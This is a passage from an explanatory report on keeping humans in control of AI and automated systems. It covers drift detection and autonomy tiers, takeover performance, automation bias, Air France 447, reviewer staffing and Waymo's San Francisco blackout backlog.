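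CUSUM can miss drift or detect it late, whatever alarm level is chosen. If auditors notice only half of the errors, a real rise from 2% to 4% looks like a rise from 1% to 2%, and a CUSUM with these settings treats the worse rate as normal. Correct answers may also arrive late. A lender might wait a year to learn that its agent has been approving bad loans.

Demotion works best on a narrow class of actions, but a narrow class can take a long time to produce enough audited cases. If a company audits only ten foreign invoices a week, it needs almost a year to reach 500. It should audit rare or costly types at a higher rate instead of drawing one random sample from everything.

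Wu and colleagues also use CUSUM. Their baseline comes from "shadow mode", in which the agent drafts actions but doesn't carry them out. They don't specify alarm levels, so each hospital would have to set its own based on the consequences of errors and its number of cases.

### Detecting drift without correct answers

Some detectors need no audit, so they can react sooner. The most direct one compares recent inputs with those from the period when the system earned its tier. If the number of foreign invoices jumps from 50 to 250 a day, the company can see it that evening, long before the audits show a rise in errors. But many changes in the inputs are harmless, and a change in tax rules may not show up in them at all.

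Dai and colleagues monitor the system's decisions instead. In a supply chain, a small change in customer demand can cause ever larger swings in the orders each firm places with its supplier. They suggest using a control chart to track how much orders vary compared with demand. The chart can reveal an unstable ordering agent before anyone knows which orders were mistakes, but an agent whose orders are stable may still be consistently wrong.

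A company can count how often reviewers override the agent. This count is easy to collect, but it depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. The override rate may rise because the agent has got worse or because a new reviewer is stricter, and it may fall because the agent has improved or because people have stopped reading. The measure isn't available at the higher tiers, where nobody reviews individual cases.

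Staff overrides of ClinGuard's warnings are similarly ambiguous. Wu and colleagues treat frequent overrides as a sign of alert fatigue. If overrides exceed a set ceiling, the hospital loosens the warning threshold in shadow mode, and clinicians must then judge a sample of cases before the new threshold takes effect. This review is essential because tired staff may dismiss warnings that are correct.

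Wu and colleagues also monitor the mix of verdicts from ClinGuard's checker, which they summarise as an entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of each verdict in the window. *H* is low when one verdict dominates. A mature system may have a low value because nearly everything deserves approval, so the alarm depends on a departure from that unit's own baseline in either direction. The summary throws away something important, though. A week with 80% approvals and 20% revisions has exactly the same entropy as a week with 20% approvals and 80% revisions. A hospital should plot the approval rate alongside it.

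These signals are better used to prompt an audit than to replace one. The exception is when inputs fall outside the operational design domain, such as scans from a new make of machine. The system has no track record on such inputs, so the hospital should lower its autonomy for them at once and audit afterwards.

### The FDA's position on updates and monitoring

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has done more to address planned updates than drift. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changing a device that went through the FDA's premarket approval process generally requires a supplementary application, unless the change follows an authorised plan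 and the device remains safe and effective.

The final guidance on such plans for AI dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and its recommendations are not binding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the guidance includes a flowchart and six scenarios that show when a plan is enough and when a manufacturer needs a new submission. The firm advises manufacturers to tie each foreseeable update to protocols for data, testing, labelling and monitoring, and then carry out the update exactly as planned.

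An authorised plan lets a manufacturer release an update without asking the FDA again. The plan doesn't show that the new version works as well as the old one on a particular hospital's patients, so the hospital still has reason to review the system's autonomy tier.

The FDA's policy on monitoring after release is less settled. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is marked non-binding and "not for implementation". MedTech Dive reports that the draft covers monitoring of devices in real use and that, as of April 2026, the agency's device centre planned to finalise it. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA has also asked the public how to measure and manage the performance of AI devices, including what stands in the way and which incentives might help. Because the draft is non-binding,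 a hospital that wants drift to lower a system's autonomy has to write that rule itself.

### Rules for moving up and down

*HAIF* (Human–AI Integration Framework; Bara, 2026) proposes promotion and demotion rules for teams that share work with AI. At Tier 1, the AI assists a person. A person reviews all its output at Tier 2 and only a sample at Tier 3. At Tier 4, the AI works within set limits under periodic audit. ClinGuard has three levels: shadow mode, human approval of every action, and limited autonomy for low-risk administrative work.

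| Scheme | To move up | To move down |
|---|---|---|
| HAIF, by Bara | 3, 5 and 8 work cycles for the three steps up; error rate below a threshold; no critical errors; enough capacity to check the work | Immediately after a critical error or if checking capacity runs short; after two cycles above the error threshold |
| ClinGuard, by Wu and colleagues | Stable rate of safety interceptions, few reversed actions, response times within target | Automatically after near-misses, delays, gaps between patient groups or unusual verdict patterns |
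| ARC, by Eide and Holt | 400 supervised hours; at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours; fallback steps followed at least 98% of the time; no unresolved injury or near-miss | Automatically by one level when performance falls short; suspension after a minor injury or near-miss; revocation after a serious one |

All three make it harder to gain autonomy than to lose it. Bara argues that this is justified because teams under pressure tend to delegate too much too soon, and lets any team member demote the AI without formal approval. With the two-week cycles in Bara's example, an AI needs at least 32 weeks to climb from Tier 1 to Tier 4, but can fall back in a day after one critical error.

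It responds to drift more slowly, because the error rate has to exceed the threshold for two consecutive cycles. That takes four weeks in that example, compared with about ten days for the CUSUM above. The rule also counts cycles instead of cases. If a team produces five reports per cycle, an AI could reach the top tier after eight cycles and only 40 reports at Tier 3. Even if all 40 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Requiring a minimum number of audited cases would fix this.

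The capacity rule creates a different problem, because demotion adds review work. A team with too few people to check samples at Tier 3 would have to check everything at Tier 2. It would have to give the AI less work at the same time, or find more reviewers before it needs them.

ClinGuard lowers a system's autonomy automatically, without waiting for a meeting, but it has not yet responded to drift in live use. Wu and colleagues built the control and found that it takes effect about half a millisecond after a cluster of vetoes. That speed matters little for drift, because nearly all of the delay comes from gathering evidence. Restoring autonomy is slower by design. To set a threshold, they suggest a working minimum of a few hundred cases for each procedure and hospital unit. Clinicians who did not write the procedure judge a sample of those cases.

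Bara describes HAIF's cycle counts as reasoned estimates, and the framework has not been field-tested. ARC's standard is more precise, so its evidence requirement is easier to test.

### Are 400 supervised hours enough?

ARC's figures apply to a robot that works near people in an institution, such as one that delivers meals in a care home. The robot starts under supervision at A2 and can move to A3, conditional autonomy, after 400 hours. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one intervention in those 400 hours.

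If interventions occur at random at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*, which statisticians use as a 95% upper bound on the rate. For 400 hours without an intervention, the bound is 0.75 per 100 hours, so a robot with a perfect record could need help three times as often as the limit allows. If it has had the one permitted intervention, the bound is about 1.2 per 100 hours.

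A site would need about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or 1,900 hours with one, to support a rate of 0.25 with the same confidence. At eight hours a day, 400 hours takes 50 days and 1,200 hours takes 150.

The chance that an unsuitable robot passes is also high:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing one 400-hour test | Chance of passing at least one of three tests |
|---|---|---|
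| 0.25 (at the limit) | 74% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 49% |

A site needs to limit repeat attempts, or at least count the failed ones. As the last column shows, a robot that needs help three times as often as allowed has about an even chance of promotion if its owner can start again after failing.

If the requirement were 1,200 hours with no interventions, a good robot that needs help 0.1 times per 100 hours would pass only 30% of the time. In ARC's favour, promotion at 400 hours is not final, because the site keeps measuring and the robot drops a level automatically if it no longer meets the conditions. Eide and Holt could reasonably treat the 400 hours as entry to a probation period, but the site should not describe the robot as having demonstrated the 0.25 rate until it has a longer record.

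Eide and Holt call the values informed proposals that have not been empirically shown to be optimal. Their paper is a company preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. They hope that ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care, will supply data for better thresholds.

More hours won't help if interventions are miscounted. ARC includes only interventions "attributable to robot behaviour", so someone other than the person seeking the system's promotion to a higher tier should decide which ones qualify. The intervention rate also falls if supervisors stop watching closely. A site could check for this by having a second person review recordings of some uneventful shifts.

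Updates make a long record harder to build. If the manufacturer releases a new model every month and each release resets the count, a robot working eight hours a day will never reach 400 hours, let alone 1,200. If no release resets it, the record combines hours from different models. A site could keep the old hours when an update doesn't affect the task, and require a replay of stored cases and a shorter supervised period when it does. ARC also requires separate evidence when a robot moves to a more demanding setting, so hours in a care home don't count towards autonomy in a private house.

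## How well do people take over when asked?

Every trigger described so far ends with a request to a person, who must notice it, understand the situation and act well. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Standardization*, divide a car takeover in much the same way. Success at one task can hide failure at another. For example, a driver may grab the wheel within a second without knowing which lane is free, and a manager may open a payment request at once but approve it without checking the supplier.

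### How long drivers take

Most measurements come from driving simulators. Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

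Take-over times vary widely between drivers, even within one experiment. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took back control on a simulated motorway when there was no emergency. They responded more slowly and less consistently when they had been reading a newspaper. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

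The average takeover time is a poor basis for a response window, because some drivers respond much more slowly. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Half of drivers would respond within 2.7 seconds, but one in 20 would need more than 5.8 seconds and about one in 50 would need more than 7. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that designing for the mean puts these slower drivers at risk.

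Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing one experiment with another.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | +0.49 seconds |
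| Looking at a hands-free screen or similar task | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request (few studies) | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 seconds |

The first row shows that a long takeover time doesn't always mean a driver couldn't have responded sooner. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers should give people enough time instead of trying to make them respond as fast as possible.

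Experiments may also make drivers look readier than they would be on an ordinary journey. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers. Each request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, and participants were told to respond promptly. A driver two hours into a quiet motorway trip has had no such practice. Published averages also tend to exclude drivers who never respond, because those drivers have no takeover time.

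Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These figures are hard to apply to private owners if the drivers were trained testers already watching the road.

### Why a fast reaction can be a bad one

A driver's first movement of the wheel is a poor guide to how well they then drive. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed the steering and eye movements of 37 drivers in a simulator after the automation switched off. The drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, which at 70 miles per hour is more than a kilometre of driving.

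In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration and braking, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Fast takeovers may not be what causes the crashes, since drivers react fastest when a crash is already close. Even so, a manufacturer cannot offer a low average takeover time as proof of safety.

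Getting the hands back on the wheel is the easiest part of a takeover to do quickly. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed between scenarios, so most of the variation in takeover time must come from working out what to do. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports another simulator experiment, in which drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Awareness affected the quality of the takeover less than another factor in the study did, so a well-informed driver may still drive badly.

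Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over before the car reaches the hazard. *Take over!*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, tested inattentive drivers in a simulator with windows of 5 and 7 seconds. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times were 2.10 and 2.89 seconds, but the drivers' awareness was low even with the longer window. Other studies in the review recommend windows ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

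Longer windows have costs too. At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds and 500 metres in 15, so its sensors would have to recognise an obstacle half a kilometre away. Drivers may also dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose adapting the window to the driver:

response window = predicted takeover time + buffer

If the car predicts that a driver who is reading needs 4 seconds, and the designer wants a 5-second buffer, the car should request a takeover 9 seconds ahead. The buffer gives the driver time to steer or brake after the first input. The proposal is promising, but Liang and colleagues say it needs further investigation, and a prediction that is right on average would still be too short for many slow responders. For a planned hand-off, such as leaving a motorway, the car can make the request much earlier because the exit is on its map.

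### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person who takes over may be badly placed to do so. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but the argument applies wherever a system does the routine work:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and leave the operator the ones they don't. The remaining tasks are therefore often the hardest.
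2. The operator also has to watch for failures. People are bad at this when little happens, and Bainbridge cites research in which attention declined within about half an hour.
3. Manual skill fades without use. So does the knowledge of how to handle unusual situations, which people acquire by acting and seeing the result.
4. An operator who has been controlling a process knows its recent history. One who has only been watching must reconstruct it before making a good decision, often under time pressure.
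5. As the automation improves, failures become rarer, so the operator gets even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

As an example of her fourth step, plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who gets an unexpected takeover request has a few seconds to do the same.

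Whether Bainbridge's problem outweighs the benefits of automation depends on how much harm errors do in the cases left to people. Suppose an office's staff handle 1,000 routine cases a year with a 1% error rate and 10 hard cases with a 10% error rate, making 11 errors in total. An AI then takes over the routine cases and gets 0.1% of them wrong, while the staff, now out of practice, get 30% of the hard ones wrong. Total errors fall from 11 to four, but errors on hard cases rise from one to three. If an error on a hard case does ten times as much harm as one on a routine case, total harm rises by more than half.

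### Monitoring and skill loss

The evidence on monitoring broadly supports her second step, with some complications. Merat and colleagues report that in earlier experiments at their laboratory, drivers looked at the road less as automation increased, and more often did things like watch a DVD. They looked up again when traffic became denser, but their driving got worse when they were busy with something else and had to take over to get around an incident. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier research on partial automation, where the driver must keep supervising, as mixed. Some studies found an unsuitable mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

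Skill loss is harder to study because it takes months or years and few organisations measure performance without the automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. It compares examinations that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

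The fall was six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result is worrying for anyone who expects long practice to protect against skill loss. But it is weak evidence that using AI caused the fall, because the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods or, after the AI was introduced, to examinations with or without it. A change in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would call for a different remedy from retraining.

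Different skills seem to fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than they were used to. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. If this holds elsewhere, an organisation that tests only whether people can still operate the controls will miss the more serious loss.

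### Automation bias

A person who understands the request may still give too much weight to the machine's answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

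| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They were reading images for a study, with no patients waiting for the results, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment still shows why an organisation should measure a reviewer's error rate with the AI's suggestion on the screen. A reviewer who errs on 18% of cases when working alone could err on most of the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones the review is meant to catch.

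### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone measured the overall effect of combining people with AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared the combination with people alone, and with either the people or the AI, whichever did better in that experiment.

People working with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.64 standard deviations. But on average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the result worse.

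| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, such as classifying an image | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Two experiments in the analysis illustrate the last two rows. In one, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

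The result for creation tasks comes from only about a tenth of the data. It may reflect a different way of dividing the work, since a person can write the part that needs insight and leave the routine text to the AI. In a decision task, the person usually sees the AI's answer and then chooses, as in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis.

For the same reason, the findings apply only partly to hand-offs. They apply most directly to approval requests, and less to a system such as CoDoC, which passes on only the cases where the person does better. As in learning to defer, passing a case to a person for a fresh decision improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the system on such cases, though the law may require the hand-off anyway.

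### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 *Final Report* by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes a crew that noticed the abrupt hand-off at once but never understood what was happening.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

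The co-pilot who was flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls. That takeover time would be among the fastest in any simulator study. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of the situation either. The aircraft hit the water a little more than four minutes after the hand-off.

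The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The pilots could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a suitable pitch and engine thrust until the probes cleared, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. Neither co-pilot had trained for that procedure at high altitude, or for flying the aircraft by hand there. This fits Bainbridge's third step, because the automation had done the work that would have given the pilots practice.

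The information they received made things worse. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no cockpit message clearly reported this, so the pilots had to infer the cause from consequences such as the disconnected autopilot. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times, and at moments its guidance may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Later, when the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again, as if this were a mistake.

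One accident cannot show how often such hand-offs fail. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and continued safely. The BEA attributed the loss of control to a combination of causes, including surprise and the breakdown of cooperation between the pilots, so a better message alone might not have saved the aircraft.

### What a request should contain

A request should tell the person why the system is handing over, what state it leaves, which options are open, how much time remains and what happens by default. An invoice agent that finds unfamiliar bank details might send the following:

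| Element | What the invoice agent would write |
|---|---|
| Reason | The bank account on this invoice differs from the one in the contract. |
| State | I have not sent the €4,200. I paid this supplier's last two invoices to the old account. |
| Options | Phone the supplier on the number in the contract, pay the old account, or reject the invoice. |
| Time left | Payment is due at 16:00 today. |
| Default | If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold and a late fee of €30 applies. |

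The evidence for these elements is uneven. It is fairly good for the signal itself, since drivers respond faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. For the *reason*, Air France 447 is a strong illustration but only one case. Requests that indicate where a hazard is have not made drivers respond faster on average, although Zhang and colleagues point out that they could still improve how well drivers respond.

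The finding that drivers with better awareness respond sooner supports describing the *state*. No result above tests how much detail to include. A long status report would use up the time it is supposed to save, so a car should give only what the driver needs for the next manoeuvre, but an office system can link to the full record.

*Options* carry a risk, because people can accept a recommended one without thinking. Explanations may not help much, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well human-AI combinations performed. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. When there is time, the invoice agent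 should therefore list the options without recommending one, and reveal its preference only after the reviewer has chosen. In an emergency, a single clear instruction is probably better.

Knowing how much time is left before they must take over should help people plan. Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering and attention were steadier when the automation switched off at predictable intervals, and drivers who can anticipate a request respond about half a second sooner. Neither finding comes from a direct test of a countdown. In the experiment with the 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds on average to take over, which suggests that they used the time but doesn't show that they drove better.

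The case for stating the *default* is based only on reasoning. A reviewer who knows what will happen without an answer can finish a more urgent task first if silence only delays a payment, but not if it will cancel an order. Stating the default also exposes bad choices, because a designer who has to write "if nobody answers, I will delete the database" is likely to reconsider.

### Checking that the person is ready

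A system can check readiness before it transfers control, but the easiest signs to measure are not the most informative. Hands on the wheel show that a driver is physically ready and a click shows that a reviewer is at the screen, but a person can do either without understanding the situation.

In one of the drives that Merat and colleagues tested, the automation switched off whenever eye tracking showed that the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. By the third time this happened, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. But the rule also handed over control when the driver was least ready, and drivers' attention was less steady afterwards than when the automation switched off at fixed intervals. A better design would use the same measurement to warn the driver and start the response window earlier, and the system would keep driving until the driver's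 eyes had been back on the road for a few seconds. This works only if the system can still drive safely while it waits.

For office decisions, the system can require a detail that the reviewer has to look up. Before approving a changed bank account, for example, the reviewer might have to enter the last four digits of the account number in the original contract. This is harder to do by habit than ticking a confirmation box, though a reviewer can still copy the digits without thinking about why they changed. The check plausibly helps, but it is untested here.

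Readiness also depends on what the person did in the months before the request. Li and colleagues argue that people who make these judgements need practice as well as evidence and effective ways to intervene. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator where that was too risky. The invoice company could give each reviewer 20 ordinary foreign invoices a month to decide without seeing the agent's answer. At €20 each, that would cost €400 per reviewer a month. Comparing the results over time would show whether a reviewer's judgement is getting worse before they have to decide a difficult case.

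## How many people must be on call?

At the invoice company, fixed gates, tripped guardrails, uncertain cases and drift audits all send work to the same team of reviewers. Demoting the agent on 250 foreign invoices a day would add 12.5 hours of daily reviewing, at three minutes per invoice. A designer who sets each trigger separately can overwhelm the team even if every threshold is sensible on its own.

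### Working out the wait

Suppose 60 requests arrive in an hour and each takes three minutes on average. That is 180 minutes of work, enough to fill the hour for three people. But three people are too few, because requests arrive unevenly and time that staff spend idle in a quiet spell can't be used to handle requests that arrive together later.

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a request has to wait. Let *A* be the load, meaning the average number of people the work keeps busy (here 3), and let *N* be the number of reviewers. Then

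P(wait) = *B* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

The chance of waiting longer than *t* minutes is P(wait) × *e*^(−(*N* − *A*)*t*/*s*), where *s* is the average handling time. With four reviewers, *B* is 13.5 and the other terms add up to 13, so 13.5/26.5, or 51%, of requests wait. Multiplying that by *e*^(−1/3) gives the share that wait longer than a minute, 37%.

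| Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait over a minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | The queue never settles | No limit |
| 4 | 75% | 37% | 92 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 12% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 4% | 6 seconds |
| 7 | 43% | 1% | 2 seconds |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short and a few long. It also assumes that any reviewer can take any request, in order of arrival, and that no request drops out of the queue. Office work may come close to meeting these assumptions on an ordinary afternoon.

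The result covers only the time before somebody picks up the request. Under the same assumptions, about half of all requests take more than two minutes to handle, so a two-minute response window would expire about half the time even with unlimited staff.

Keeping six reviewers on duty day and night takes 1,008 hours of work a week, or about 29 people working 35 hours each, before allowing for illness or holidays.

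### Why the average load misleads

Suppose one event triples the requests to 180 an hour. Six reviewers can handle 120, so the queue grows by 60 an hour. After an hour, a new request waits half an hour. If the rate then drops back to 60, the team needs another hour to clear the backlog. The team would have needed 13 reviewers to keep waits as short during the surge as they were before it.

This would barely change a monthly average. If it happens once in 30 days, the average rate rises from 60 requests an hour to 60.2, and the share of requests that wait more than a minute rises from about 3.7% to 4.2%. Nearly all the extra delay falls in two hours, which may be when delay does the most harm.

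The formula fails here because the requests are no longer independent. In a fleet of 800 driverless cars, each car might need a person's help 1% of the time. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, about eight need it at any moment, and more than 17 need it at once less than 0.2% of the time. If they all need help for the same reason, all 800 may need it at once 1% of the time and none the rest of the time. The average is eight in both cases, but a team sized for the first would be far too small for the second.

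Dai and colleagues point out that power grid planners already plan this way. These planners assume one failure, allow the prescribed corrections, and then assume a second. A review team could similarly ask what would happen if requests tripled on a day when half the reviewers could not log in.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

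Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to "markedly exceed" their usual volume (the filing gives no figure), and answers slowed. The cars waited for answers, some of them at the junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

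Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it is not a count of slow answers.

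Waymo told a City Hall hearing that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. That is one assistant for about 36 cars, so each car can use at most 1.7 minutes of an assistant's time per hour on average.

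Staffing may not have been the whole problem. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach the assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* said that the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. The company's later filing mentions only the volume of requests. Extra assistants can't answer requests that never reach them, but the published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

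Waymo's hotline for first responders also backed up. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. City dispatchers, who were already taking about 40% more emergency calls than usual, called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One ambulance, sent out at 5:14 pm, met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, so refusing new rides did not clear the streets at once.

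### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo made two changes to manage the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

The alert would have helped only from about 5 pm, when the requests surged. Waymo's cars had been detecting dark traffic signals since noon, so an alarm triggered by this shared cause of the requests could have given up to five hours' warning.

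Marking the blackout region lets cars cross more junctions without a human check. That is reasonable if knowing about the blackout makes the cars' judgement more reliable. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment. But its accounts don't include error rates for crossings with and without a check, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars now have better information or take more risk.

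San Francisco asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans scaled to fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. According to Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University called for proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, with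 a time limit of two minutes (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). Automotive Fleet traces the authority to close zones to a state law, AB 1777, rather than to the power cut.

The 30-second rule addresses the city's complaint about the hotline. It does not shorten the other queue, in which cars wait for remote assistants.

A remedy for blackouts may also do little against a different shared cause. Waymo cars stalled again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In August, the state commission's staff nevertheless approved an updated safety plan for a larger Waymo service area (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

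### Too many routine requests

A team can answer every request within seconds and still review badly if nearly all the requests need no action. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded the monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

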